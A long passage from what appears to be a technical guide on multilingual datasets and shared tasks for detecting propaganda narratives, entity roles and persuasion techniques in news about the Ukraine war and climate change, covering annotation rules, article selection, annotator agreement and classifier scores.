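| | Corrupt | Breaking laws or ethical rules for personal gain | A politician who takes bribes |
| | Incompetent | Causing harm through ignorance or poor judgement | An official who mishandles a crisis |
| | Terrorist | Using violence and terror for ideological ends | ISIS |
| | Deceiver | Twisting the truth or manipulating the public | A media outlet that engages in propaganda |
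| | Bigot | Hostile to a group or discriminating against it | Someone accused of racism |
| Innocent | Forgotten | Overlooked and left without help | Homeless people without support |
| | Exploited | Used for someone else's gain | Sweatshop workers |
| | Victim | Suffering physical or economic harm beyond its control | People hit by a hurricane or by sanctions |
| | Scapegoat | Unjustly blamed for a problem | A minority blamed for economic problems |

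The list of roles suits articles on the war better than those on climate change. The guidelines describe seven roles (martyr, peacemaker, foreign adversary, traitor, spy, terrorist and bigot) as mostly for political articles, not climate ones.

Some of the roles overlap. The full definition of "tyrant" includes corrupt officials and gives the example of officials who embezzle public funds, who also clearly fit "corrupt". In the example for "corrupt", Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, is said to have "blood on his hands", with no mention of personal gain. In an example for "foreign adversary", a Romanian politician calls Volodymyr Zelensky a traitor. An annotator could justify a different label for either of the last two examples.

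### How the telling changes the role

Stefanovitch and colleagues use Greta Thunberg to show that a person's role depends on how an article portrays them, even if their actions are the same. They group her with activists who chain themselves to trees to prevent deforestation. The guidelines label such people "rebel" if an article presents them as fighting for change, but "instigator" and secondarily "saboteur" if it presents them as troublemakers. A whistleblower can likewise be labelled "virtuous" or "traitor".

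Countries change roles just as easily. In the guidelines' example sentences, Ukraine appears as a martyr, rebel, underdog, terrorist, bigot and victim, and as forgotten and exploited. A system that learned one fixed role for Ukraine would mislabel most of these sentences.

Choosing between a favourable and an unfavourable role is often easier than choosing among the favourable ones. An admiring article about Thunberg could also cast her as a guardian, which covers leaders who demand climate action, or as virtuous, which covers activists who promote sustainability. The guidelines let annotators give a name several roles but don't explain when a rebel is also virtuous. This matters because the official score counts only exact matches.

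Totals also depend heavily on which texts researchers collect. In the memes collected by Bollici and colleagues, 57% of the roles given to climate activists are "sage", and 79% of those given to climate sceptics and deniers are "fool". But nearly all the climate memes came from sources that favour climate action. Other sources could easily have reversed the result, as the paper's example of the wise denier suggests.

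### Which mentions get a label

Annotators mark only named entities and skip the headline. Stefanovitch and colleagues define named entities broadly, as people, organisations, places and groups whose description contains a name, such as "Trump supporters", "Russian forces" and "residents of Ukraine". "Moscow", "Russia" and "Putin" count as three separate entities, but "Putin" and "Vladimir Putin" count as one.

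The entity must also be central to the story. One article reports Putin's visit to an aircraft plant, where he explains what Russia must do to win the war. The annotators didn't mark the plant or the television channel that reported the visit. The organisers admit that centrality is subjective, and advise reading the article carefully and considering what story it promotes.

An entity needs only one label for each role or set of roles, at the first mention where the role is clear. If its role changes later, the annotator marks the first mention with the new role. The guidelines illustrate this with an imaginary article that mentions NATO 20 times:

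| Mentions of NATO | Role or roles | Mention to annotate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Guardian and virtuous | 1 |
| 11 to 15 | Foreign adversary | 11 |
| 16 to 20 | Exploited | 16 |

The annotator marks three mentions and assigns four roles. The other 17 mentions also have roles but no labels, so a developer shouldn't use them as training examples of mentions without a role. The labels also don't show that NATO is a hero for half of the article and exploited for only a quarter.

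Annotators may add extra labels, however. Marking all ten of the first mentions isn't a mistake, and the curator, who settles differences between annotators, doesn't have to remove the repeats. Counts of roles therefore depend partly on the annotators' habits. In the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, the Hindi articles average 6.9 annotated mentions and the Bulgarian ones 2.4. The Hindi articles are longer, but even per thousand words they have about twice as many. Some of that gap could come from repeats.

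Annotators may assign roles from two main groups to the same mention of an entity, but the curators leave such cases out of the finished data. NATO can therefore be labelled a guardian in one paragraph and exploited in another, but a single mention can't have both labels. This excludes some of the most ambivalent portrayals, such as a sentence that presents a president as both corrupt and a victim of foreign sanctions.

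The two published versions of the rules differ on quotations. Mahmoud and colleagues tell annotators not to mark names in "indirect speech (e.g., quotes)", because central entities will probably also appear elsewhere in the article. The separate guidelines of Stefanovitch and colleagues have no such rule. Mahmoud and colleagues' own example breaks the rule by labelling "Western countries" in the article about Putin's visit, where the phrase occurs in a report of what he said. Several of the sentences that illustrate the roles are also quotations from politicians or diplomats.

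A developer should assume that some role labels describe the view of a person quoted in the article. Because the labels don't record who is speaking, researchers who use the Narrative Policy Framework can't use them to compare how often a narrator casts opponents as villains with how often the narrator claims to be the hero.

### Why the organisers narrowed "victim"

Early in the annotation, the organisers noticed that exploited, forgotten and scapegoated people are all victims in the everyday sense, so annotators could have applied "victim" to almost anyone in the innocent group. The organisers therefore limited the label to physical harm, from causes such as war, terrorism, assault and natural disasters, and economic harm, from causes such as sanctions, blockades and boycotts.

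The new definition excludes people who suffer only humiliation or a loss of reputation, which makes the article "Killing Russian Culture" a borderline case. Russia is labelled "victim" there, and cancelled concerts could count as a boycott. But most of the article's complaints are about hatred and disrespect, which the definition doesn't cover.

The four roles still overlap, even with the narrower definition of "victim". A trafficked worker is exploited and usually suffers physical or economic harm as well. The guidelines illustrate "victim" with a politician's complaint that Europe supported an American "proxy war" and helped to destroy Ukraine. If Ukraine is being destroyed for America's benefit, it is also exploited.

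Mahmoud and colleagues' paper contains both the broad and the narrow definition of a victim. Its one-page summary of the roles describes victims as people who suffer harm "due to circumstances beyond their control", and only the appendix limits this to physical and economic harm. A developer who copied the summary into a prompt would bring back the problem the organisers had tried to fix.

### What "scapegoat" can mean

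A scapegoat is someone blamed unjustly, often to divert attention from the real culprit. Judging whether the blame is unjust seems to require knowing who was responsible, which annotators don't know because they must rely on the article alone.

The guidelines' example is a sentence from an article that repeats a report by the website Modernity.news. The writer complains that the "legacy media" blamed Russia for an attack on its own energy infrastructure without offering a "sensible reason" why Moscow would do that. An annotator can't tell from this sentence who carried out the attack, but the writer clearly considers the accusation baseless. The label makes sense if it means that the article presents Russia as unjustly blamed, because annotators could not determine whether Russia really was unjustly blamed without breaking the rule on outside knowledge.

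Under this reading, a guilty party can be a scapegoat. Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, but an article that agreed with the Russian ambassador's claim that Ukraine staged the killings would cast Russia as a scapegoat.

The label also misses most actual scapegoating. Suppose a storm causes a power cut in Germany and a newspaper falsely blames the Green Party. Because the newspaper endorses the accusation, its article presents the Greens as incompetent, or perhaps as saboteurs. A second newspaper defends the Greens, and only its article presents them as scapegoats. A researcher who searched for "scapegoat" to find smear campaigns would therefore find articles rebutting the smears instead of the smears themselves.

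"Deceiver" has a similar problem, because the label implies that what the person says is untrue. In the climate example, the Met Office is labelled a deceiver because the article accuses it of deception. The annotators did not check its temperature readings. For both roles, a dashboard should use wording such as "presented as a scapegoat" or "accused of deception".

### Which roles are common and who gets none

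Mahmoud and colleagues' dataset has 6,530 role labels on 5,856 mentions, an average of 1.12 per mention. The three main roles are fairly balanced, but the fine-grained roles are not. "Victim" makes up 83.6% of the labels in the innocent group, while exploited, forgotten and scapegoat together make up 16.4%. The high share of victims isn't surprising for a dataset about a war with heavy casualties and economic sanctions.

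About 11% of the mentions have more than one role. Peacemakers are often also guardians, and scapegoats are often also exploited. The second overlap follows from the definitions, because a government that blames a minority to hide its own failures is using that minority for its own gain. An annotator could reasonably add "exploited" or leave it out. Since there are so few scapegoats, such choices can noticeably change a system's score for the role.

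Annotators must ignore groups without a proper name, such as "migrants", which probably makes the rare roles even rarer. Yet the guidelines use such groups as examples of these roles, including refugees, homeless people and indigenous populations for "forgotten", sweatshop workers for "exploited", and minority groups for "scapegoat". Annotators can give "Ukrainian refugees" a role because the phrase contains a name, but they can't give one to "refugees", even if both phrases refer to the same people.

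The rule leaves a bigger gap in the climate articles. In the news data of Frermann and colleagues, the most common victims were the environment and the general public. Under the 2025 rules, annotators would not mark either of these, or farmers, polar bears or future generations. A count of victims in the 2025 data would include the countries and cities that suffer in the war, but miss many of those presented as victims in climate reporting.

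## Collecting the articles and getting annotators to agree

Once they had their lists of labels, the organisers looked for articles likely to contain them. Most reports on the war or the climate match no narrative on the lists, so annotators working from a random sample would have spent months leaving paragraphs blank. How the organisers chose the articles affects what a classifier can learn from them.

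### From keyword search to manual review

The collection started with Europe Media Monitor, a European Commission system that collects and indexes news in more than 80 languages. Keyword queries in each language produced a large pool of articles, dated 2021 to 2024 for the war and 2015 to 2024 for climate change.

Next they scored each article for relevance using BART-large-MNLI, an older language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. They gave it the article's title and first 300 characters, together with their label-like key phrases, such as "Denazification of Ukraine" and "Climate hoax". Used zero-shot, the model scored each pair of article and phrase between 0 and 1. BART learned from English text, so its scores for Bulgarian, Hindi and Russian were probably much less reliable unless the organisers translated the text first.

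In the third step, the organisers scored each article for persuasiveness. They used an XLM-R classifier, trained on news articles from the 2023 task on persuasion techniques, to detect such techniques, and computed several measures from its output. In *Exploring the Usability of Persuasion Techniques*, Nikolaidis et al. (2024) had tested measures of this kind on eight existing datasets. Most of the measures helped to distinguish propaganda, hyperpartisan news and conspiracy theories, but the results for fake news were mixed. For climate articles, the organisers added a classifier for climate change denial which, according to Nikolaidis et al., builds on Coan et al. (2021).

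The organisers then combined all the scores in a weighted sum and ranked the articles by it. They dropped articles of 250 words or fewer, and kept the longer version of any duplicate. Finally, a team member who knew the media in that language went through the highly ranked articles and sorted them into perfect fits, average fits, uncertain cases and unfit ones. Annotators received only the perfect and average fits. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the manual sorting before the scoring, so the order may have varied.)

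After annotators finished each batch, the coordinator for each language used the counts of the labels assigned so far to choose the next batch of articles.

The dataset is therefore rich in manipulative text by design, and its label counts don't reliably show how common a narrative is in the press. Piskorski and colleagues warn that the data don't represent the media of any country and aren't balanced. Comparisons between languages are also unreliable, because the organisers set no quota for "alternative" outlets and their share varies widely. For example, "Praise of Russia" is one of the most common narratives in the Russian articles, but that could reflect the Russian press as a whole or just the outlets sampled. The dataset also contains few ordinary reports, which increases the risk that a classifier trained on it will raise false alarms on live news.

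A subtler problem is that an older model helped choose the examples that newer models learn from. An article would have ranked low if it promoted a narrative in calm prose, with few of the techniques that the XLM-R classifier recognised, or if it made its point late. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that the claim about sanctions backfiring might appear only in a small paragraph at the end of an opinion piece on military matters. The relevance score covers only the first 300 characters, roughly a tenth of a typical article in their dataset, so it would miss this claim. If the test articles went through the same filter, which seems likely, a good test score is weak evidence that a system can handle articles like these.

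The filter clearly let other articles through too. "Amplifying Climate Fears" is by far the most common climate label, even though a denial classifier should have favoured contrarian articles. The human reviewers may have corrected for the scores, or alarming coverage may be so common that it passed the filter anyway.

### Filling the gaps in Hindi and Portuguese

For Hindi and Portuguese, the usual search didn't produce enough suitable articles. The Hindi team added mainstream and partisan outlets, including NDTV, *The Hindu* and OpIndia. The Portuguese team added newspapers and political websites known for controversial opinion pieces, from Esquerda.net on the left to *Folha Nacional* on the right. Because of these additions, a difference between, say, the Portuguese and Bulgarian data may come from the mix of news and opinion.

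The Portuguese team had a further problem because the task specified European Portuguese, but most of the sources that met the criteria were Brazilian. The organisers converted Brazilian articles to European Portuguese with Google's translation service, and Portuguese annotators corrected the output by hand. This was a sensible way to get enough text, but the subject, politicians and view of the war in a converted article may still be Brazilian. Anyone using the Portuguese data to study the press in Portugal would need to separate out these articles first.

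### How large the dataset is

These are the sizes for each language in the 2025 shared task, as Piskorski and colleagues list them, with the narrative column added up afresh:

| Language | Articles with narrative labels | Articles with role labels | Mentions with a role | Articles with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 536 | 328 | 779 | 464 |
| English | 541 | 291 | 1,009 | 301 |
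| Hindi | 500 | 455 | 2,924 | 262 |
| Portuguese | 535 | 408 | 1,661 | 360 |
| Russian | 308 | 297 | 1,023 | 294 |
| Total | 2,420 | 1,779 | 7,396 | 1,681 |

The published article totals for narratives differ slightly. Piskorski and colleagues give 2,426 articles in their table and 2,427 in their text, while Stefanovitch and colleagues count 2,419. Piskorski and colleagues' table also lists 1,914 training articles and 140 development articles (which teams used to check their systems before the final test), but its rows add up to 1,782 and 178. These differences don't affect any conclusion, but a developer should count the files instead of copying a total.

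Some of the datasets probably share articles. The roles dataset of Mahmoud and colleagues has 1,378 articles, and its size matches that of the shared task's training and development sets in every language except Russian, where it has 80 fewer. The narrative dataset of Nikolaidis and colleagues has 1,465 articles according to the paper's table and 1,476 according to its text, with none in Hindi. Its test set has 35 Bulgarian, 41 English, 35 Portuguese and 32 Russian articles, the same numbers as the shared task's development sets, so these are probably the same articles. A team that tuned its system on the development set therefore shouldn't treat this test set as an independent check.

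Some labels remain very rare even in the full dataset. The label "spy" appears 30 times, "martyr" 40 times and "scapegoat" 58 times, of which only three are in Bulgarian.

### Two annotators and a curator

More than 35 people annotated the articles over more than eight months. Each language had a coordinator and three to six annotators, who had a background in linguistics, social science or international relations, or had done annotation before. They studied the guidelines, attended live demonstrations and practised on sample articles before the main work began. The organisers told them to set aside their opinions of the topics and people in the articles.

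Two annotators labelled each article in INCEpTION, a web-based annotation tool. Each annotator first marked the roles, then went through the article paragraph by paragraph for narratives, then chose the dominant narrative, highlighted the evidence for it and wrote the explanation. Because the same person did all three tasks, nobody had to read an article twice. This may also have made the labels depend on each other, since an annotator who has just marked Ukraine as a tyrant is primed to see "Discrediting Ukraine" in the next paragraph. If a classifier detects narratives better when it is given the roles, part of the improvement could come from the order in which annotators worked.

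A curator then compared the two versions and could accept either, combine them or write a new one. Teams met every week to discuss difficult cases, and the coordinators also met weekly among themselves so that a label would mean the same thing in each language. Mahmoud and colleagues write that curators checked the role labels less often as quality improved, but continued to make random checks.

One software tool helped to find inconsistencies between languages by comparing how often each team used each label. If a label was unusually common or rare in one language, the organisers took a random sample of its uses in all the languages, translated them into English and reviewed them. But an unusual count could also reflect real differences between the articles, such as those caused by a different media landscape, and the organisers couldn't easily tell because they hadn't recorded the outlets'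 leanings. Stefanovitch and colleagues now recommend recording as much information about each article as possible.

Another tool grouped annotated passages by meaning and flagged those whose labels didn't fit their group. The tool had worked well in earlier projects, where annotators marked short spans, but it flagged far fewer cases among paragraphs, whose meanings are harder to compare. A paragraph might mention gas prices, a NATO summit and Zelensky's popularity, but get its label from only one of these.

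Stefanovitch and colleagues list several things they would do differently. INCEpTION displayed the annotators' versions one above the other, so curators struggled to compare them and needed a side-by-side view. Coordinators also lacked real-time agreement figures, which they could have used to change the pairing of annotators. According to the guidelines, the tool also couldn't limit the menu of sub-narratives to those under the chosen narrative, but Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a menu that did. If the filter was missing for some of the work, a few sub-narratives may have ended up under the wrong narrative. A developer can check for this with a short script.

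Their advice to choose all the articles before annotation starts is harder to follow. Choosing and labelling articles at the same time disrupted the work, but it also let the coordinators use the label counts from one batch to look for rare labels in the next. A team that chooses all its articles in advance can't make that adjustment. A small pilot round would be a reasonable compromise.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

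The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label. It can be misleading, because two people who both answer "victim" nearly every time will agree often, even if neither of them reads the article. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the formula as

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

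Observed disagreement is how often the annotators differed. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if all their labels were randomly reassigned. Alpha is 1 if they never differ, 0 if they differ as often as expected by chance, and negative if they differ more often than that.

Suppose two annotators label ten mentions as either "victim" or "scapegoat", disagree on two, and between them use each label ten times. The observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20. For any one label, ten of the other 19 are of the opposite kind, so the expected disagreement is 10 ÷ 19, or 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.526, which is about 0.62.

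If the annotators still disagree on two mentions but agree on "victim" for the other eight, they have used "victim" 18 times and "scapegoat" twice, and have never agreed on "scapegoat". Two labels drawn at random will then differ only 19% of the time, so alpha falls to −0.06 even though the annotators still agree on 80% of the mentions.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, had a similar result. Pairs of human annotators judged whether an automatic scorer had identified persuasion techniques correctly. They gave the same answer 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a close relative of alpha, was only 0.19. Given those two figures, the agreement expected by chance was about 69%. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

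### How far the annotators agreed

Piskorski and colleagues calculated alpha for the fine-grained labels in each language:

| | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Portuguese | Hindi | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 0.460 | 0.436 | 0.733 | 0.467 | 0.489 | 0.522 |
| Narratives | 0.388 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.462 |
| Explanations | 0.409 | 0.338 | 0.540 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.449 |

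Alpha compares labels, not prose, so the last row presumably measures whether annotators chose the same dominant narrative, not whether they wrote similar explanations.

All three overall alpha values are below the 0.667 that the organisers cite as recommended, though they add that agreement on narratives is higher than in earlier tasks of similar complexity. James reports criticism of fixed thresholds as too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and it would be odd to require the same alpha for choosing among 38 sub-narratives as for deciding whether an email is spam. But whatever the reason for a low alpha, it means that another pair of annotators would have produced noticeably different labels.

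The overall figures also somewhat overstate agreement. In every row, "All" is higher than four of the five languages. Bulgarian accounts for part of this, but combining different material can also raise alpha. For broad narratives, Nikolaidis and colleagues report 0.524 on climate change, 0.533 on the war, and 0.571 for both together. Nobody confuses a climate label with a war label, so mixing the two subjects increases the expected disagreement without adding any actual disagreement. For a developer interested in only one subject, the figure for that subject is more relevant.

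Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the high Bulgarian figure for roles to the small number of entities in those articles. This isn't very convincing, because Russian articles have almost as few mentions (2.8 per article against 2.4 in Bulgarian) and the lowest agreement, while Hindi articles have by far the most mentions and agreement similar to English. Bulgarian also has the highest agreement on narratives and explanations, where the number of entities shouldn't matter much. The organisers thank a professional annotation company, DataBee, for its work on the Bulgarian data, and a team that works together full-time may have developed more consistent habits. The Bulgarian articles may also have been more clear-cut. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better, since two annotators can make the same mistake.

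Agreement is harder to measure for roles because annotators had to decide which names to mark before giving them a role. Mahmoud and colleagues treated two marked spans as the same if they overlapped by at least half their length. Alpha normally ignores an item that only one person labelled. If the organisers calculated it that way, 0.522 measures agreement on which role a name has, but not on whether to mark the name. James describes another measure, gamma, that covers both decisions.

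Most disagreements about narratives were fairly small. When two annotators chose different sub-narratives for a paragraph, both belonged to the same narrative 67% of the time. In the four languages that Nikolaidis and colleagues studied, agreement was 0.571 on broad narratives and 0.480 on sub-narratives. The labels are therefore more reliable for an analyst who needs to know only that an article discredits the West than for one who needs to know whether it portrays the West as weak or as tired of Ukraine.

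Annotators agreed less on climate change than on the war. Agreement on sub-narratives was 0.408 for climate change and 0.479 for the war, and only 0.283 for English climate articles. Nikolaidis and colleagues blame the disagreement on a small set of labels, five for the war and seven for climate change. But leaving those out raises agreement on sub-narratives only to 0.516 for the war and 0.452 for climate change, so the difficulty extends beyond a few badly written definitions.

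### What low agreement means for a classifier's score

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which models did better than the agreement between two annotators, which people often assume is the upper limit for a classifier. This happened especially when the annotators were noisy.

Disagreement between annotators lowers the best score a system can reach, but not to the level of their agreement with each other. Suppose two annotators choose between two labels and each picks the right one 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. A system that always found the right label would score 80% against either annotator, and no system could score higher, because the other 20% of each annotator's labels are wrong. A system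 can learn to find the right label from imperfect labels because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many training examples.

If annotators' mistakes aren't random, a classifier trained on their labels will learn them. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes simulating both the true labels and the predictions to estimate the highest score a dataset can support. A classifier that does better than a realistic model of a human may only have learned noise in the data. In a case study on detecting controversial topics, scores on a commonly used dataset had already reached that point, so higher scores no longer showed which technique was better.

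The 2025 agreement figures don't show such a limit. Alpha and F1 are different scales, so an alpha of 0.462 doesn't mean that a system with a sample F1 of 0.462 is as good as a human. Systems are also scored against the curators' labels, which should be more reliable than a single annotator's, though the published figures don't show by how much. Nor does agreement predict which language is easiest for the systems. The highest winning score on narratives was in Hindi (0.535), where annotators agreed least, while the winner in Bulgarian, where they agreed most, scored 0.460.

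The missing number would take little work to get. A second curator could label a hundred or so articles without seeing the first curator's choices, and the organisers could score those labels as they score a competing system's, using the exact match ratio for roles and sample F1 for narratives. A system that scored 0.55 on narratives would be nearly as good as a trained human if the second curator scored 0.60, but far worse if the second curator scored 0.90.

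### Whether to settle disagreements at all

The curators had to choose one answer for each article. James argues that disagreement is not merely noise, and cites research in which models learned better when they considered who had assigned each label. Piskorski and colleagues acknowledge that their data are probably somewhat subjective. For example, two careful readers could easily disagree about the Bulgarian article on Arctic ice, but a classifier learns only from the label the curator chose.

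Other disagreements are slips, and keeping them would add noise. *Consistency is Key* (2023) suggests separating slips from real differences of interpretation by giving annotators some of the same texts again later. Someone who changes their own answer was probably unsure or careless. If both annotators stick to their answers, the disagreement is more likely to be real. Researchers in the field rarely report this check.

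Some disagreements between annotators are also worth settling by rule. Whether a sentence gets the "puppet" label or the one for Western indifference to Ukraine is partly a matter of convention, and an analyst who counts these claims needs every annotator to follow the same convention. In any case, two annotators per article are too few to estimate how readers in general would disagree.

The organisers could publish both annotators' original labels alongside the curated ones, since INCEpTION keeps them separately. Developers could then see which labels were disputed, give them less weight in training, or check whether a system's errors fall mainly on paragraphs where the annotators also disagreed. Missing a label that both annotators agreed on is a much more serious error than missing one that a curator had to decide.

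## Detecting persuasion techniques

The 2025 shared task didn't include detecting persuasion techniques, so the evidence on detecting them comes from other competitions and datasets. Most of these use or adapt the list of techniques from SemEval's 2023 task. The 2025 organisers also used a classifier trained on the 2023 articles to help choose articles for their own task.

### The list of techniques

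The 2023 list has 23 techniques in six groups:

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Casting doubt, questioning the reputation, name calling, appeal to hypocrisy, guilt by association |
| Justification | Appeals to fear or prejudice, authority, values and popularity; flag waving |
| Simplification | False dilemma, causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification |
| Distraction | Whataboutism, straw man, red herring |
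| Call | Appeal to time, slogans, conversation killer |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, deliberate vagueness |

For the Slavic corpus, Piskorski and colleagues added appeal to pity to the distraction category and false equivalence to the simplification category. The definitions below are shortened from theirs, and the examples are invented.

| Technique | What the writer does | Example |
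|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses emotionally charged words | "Oil companies are butchering the planet." |
| Name calling | Puts a charged label on a person or group | "The climate cultists have blocked the motorway again." |
| Guilt by association | Links the target to something the audience hates | "The Nazis protected forests too, so we know what the Greens are." |
| Appeal to fear | Makes the alternative frightening | "If we stop sending shells, Russian tanks will be in Warsaw by Christmas." |
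| Whataboutism | Answers criticism with a counter-accusation | "You complain about Bucha, but what about Iraq?" |
| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of an opponent's view | "Our critics want a ceasefire because they think Putin is a man of peace." |
| Causal oversimplification | Gives one cause where there are several | "Electricity is expensive because of wind turbines." |

One sentence can contain several techniques. The sentence about tanks could also count as consequential oversimplification, since it jumps from a decision to a disaster without proving any of the steps between them. "Cultists" and "butchering" are both emotionally charged, but only "cultists" is name calling, because it labels somebody.

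### Spans, sentences and paragraphs

In one part of SemEval's 2020 task, teams had to find spans, the exact words that carry a persuasion technique. In the other, they received the correct spans and had to name the techniques, and the best F1 was 0.62. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) reports 8,981 marked examples in the task's 536 English articles. Performance on unmarked articles should be lower, because a system must also find the spans itself.

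Span scores usually give partial credit. Suppose an annotator marks "bloodthirsty junta" (18 characters) as name calling in "The bloodthirsty junta in Kyiv has sold the country", and a system marks "The bloodthirsty junta in Kyiv" (30 characters). The system's precision is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60, its recall is 1.0, and its F1 is 0.75. If the task also asks for the technique, as in *ProBel*, a system that marks exactly the right words but labels them loaded language gets no credit.

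People also find it hard to agree on spans. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites the agreement figures for a 2019 corpus of English news. Gamma agreement on spans and their techniques was only 0.24 to 0.28 at first, and rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after a third annotator helped settle the differences.

Classifying whole sentences or paragraphs avoids disagreement about where a span ends. When Jose and colleagues switched from phrases to sentences on the 2019 corpus, their F1 for six common techniques rose from 0.30 to 0.82. Most of that gain probably comes from the task being easier. To balance the training data, they also removed some sentences that contained no technique, so the detector may raise more false alarms on ordinary news, where most sentences contain none.

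SemEval's 2023 task and the 2025 Slavic task both scored predictions at the paragraph level. Paragraph labels are enough for counting techniques, but an editor who sees a flag on a 120-word paragraph will want to know which words caused it.

### Training an encoder or prompting an LLM

In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) describe a typical encoder system that they built as a baseline for the competitors. They fine-tuned XLM-R on labelled paragraphs pooled from all the available languages. The model scores each paragraph from 0 to 1 for each of the 25 techniques, and the system reports every technique that scores above 0.3.

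The threshold matters a lot for rare techniques. A model that has seen few examples of whataboutism will rarely give it a high score, so a system with a threshold that suits loaded language may never report whataboutism. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) reports that the three best teams in a competition on Ukrainian Telegram posts all tuned their thresholds. To find spans, an encoder can instead label each token as the beginning of a span, the continuation of one, or neither.

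The wording of the prompt affects how well an LLM detects persuasion techniques. In *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, Jose and Greenstadt (2025) gave two small OpenAI models a paragraph and definitions of the techniques. They instructed the models to compare the paragraph with each technique, answer yes or no, and quote the exact words that supported each yes. They also instructed them to answer yes only if their confidence was at least 0.99, although the models don't calculate a reliable probability. In trials with GPT-4o mini, this prompt raised micro F1 by 6 to 11 points over a simple list of definitions. Adding two examples per technique raised it by another 2 to 4 points.

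A developer also has to decide whether to ask about all the techniques at once. Jose and Greenstadt compared one prompt covering all 25 with two prompts covering about half each. On the test data, two prompts improved o4-mini's micro F1 by 8 points in Slovene, by 1 to 2 points in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian, and not at all in Croatian. In their trials, two prompts found more techniques but raised more false alarms. They didn't try one prompt per technique because of the cost.

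Piskorski and colleagues tested separate questions only for the six broad groups. Across five LLMs and three languages, their published scores average a macro F1 of about 0.27 with one yes-or-no question per group and 0.25 with one question for all six, a small gain for six times as many requests. In the Slavic task, the FactUE team used 25 yes-or-no questions, with definitions that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten. It came second in Polish on macro F1 (0.29) but scored 0.05 or less in the other four languages, and the published results don't show why.

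Another option is to prompt in two stages. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) first has an LLM choose among seven broad categories, then asks it only about the techniques within the chosen category. The second prompt is much shorter, but it can't recover a technique if the LLM chose the wrong category.

Treating each technique separately seems to help encoders too. Jose and colleagues got better results from six classifiers, one per technique, than from a single classifier for all six. For an LLM, though, I expect that requiring quoted evidence matters more than the number of prompts, judging by the gains above.

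### The 2025 Slavic shared task

The Slavic task used parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, along with Russian texts that the organisers describe as social media posts in one place and as news articles in another. Many of the texts concern the war. The Bulgarian debates cover military aid to Ukraine, and the Croatian ones cover energy policy during the war. The annotators worked in pairs with a curator, as in the 2025 shared task. Neither the main text of the competition paper nor the later corpus paper gives a figure for agreement between annotators, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

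Fifteen teams registered and nine submitted results. They had to say whether each paragraph contained any technique (detection) and, if so, which ones (classification). The fifth column below is calculated from the published paragraph counts, and the other scores are the best any team achieved.

| Language | Test paragraphs | With a technique | Detection F1 | F1 for always answering "yes" | Classification, micro F1 | Classification, macro F1 |
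|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 1,361 | 54% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 74 | 46% | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 729 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 590 | 75% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 487 | 32% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, though Piskorski and colleagues call the task relatively simple. A program that answers "yes" for every paragraph has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of paragraphs that contain a technique. In Russian, such a program would have an F1 of 0.86, and the winning system did barely better. This comparison assumes that the official F1 measures the "yes" answers, as it did when the organisers selected their baseline. The Slovene result is much stronger. The Croatian score is based on only 74 paragraphs, so a single answer can change it by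 more than a point.

Classification is harder, and no team reached 0.5 on either micro or macro F1. Jose and Greenstadt's prompts had the best macro F1 in every language except Croatian, but the best micro F1 only in Bulgarian and Polish. Fine-tuned encoders had the best micro F1 in the other three languages. This resembles the results for entity roles, where an LLM without training examples did relatively well on rare labels. The organisers consider the scores too low for practical use, even for the easier techniques.

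### Scores for single techniques

In 2026, Piskorski and colleagues published the Bulgarian, Polish and Russian texts as a corpus of 222 documents, with labels for sentences as well as spans. For each language, the number of documents equals the competition's training and test sets combined, so the corpus isn't independent evidence. The war is a topic in 52% of the Bulgarian documents, 58% of the Russian ones and 9% of the Polish ones. Only ten documents deal with climate change.

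The researchers fine-tuned one encoder per language to find techniques in single sentences. These are some of the F1 scores, with the number of test sentences in brackets:

| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 0.68 (38) | 0.27 (11) | 0.27 (22) |
| Casting doubt | 0.53 (62) | 0.22 (26) | 0.15 (20) |
| Loaded language | 0.42 (37) | 0.59 (44) | 0.17 (63) |
| Red herring | 0.40 (15) | 0.40 (7) | 0 (10) |
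| Straw man | 0.29 (10) | 0 (6) | 0 (10) |
| Repetition | 0.17 (16) | 0.21 (45) | 0 (3) |
| Whataboutism | 0.17 (8) | 0 (3) | 0 (5) |
| Guilt by association | 0 (2) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) |
| All 25 techniques (macro F1) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

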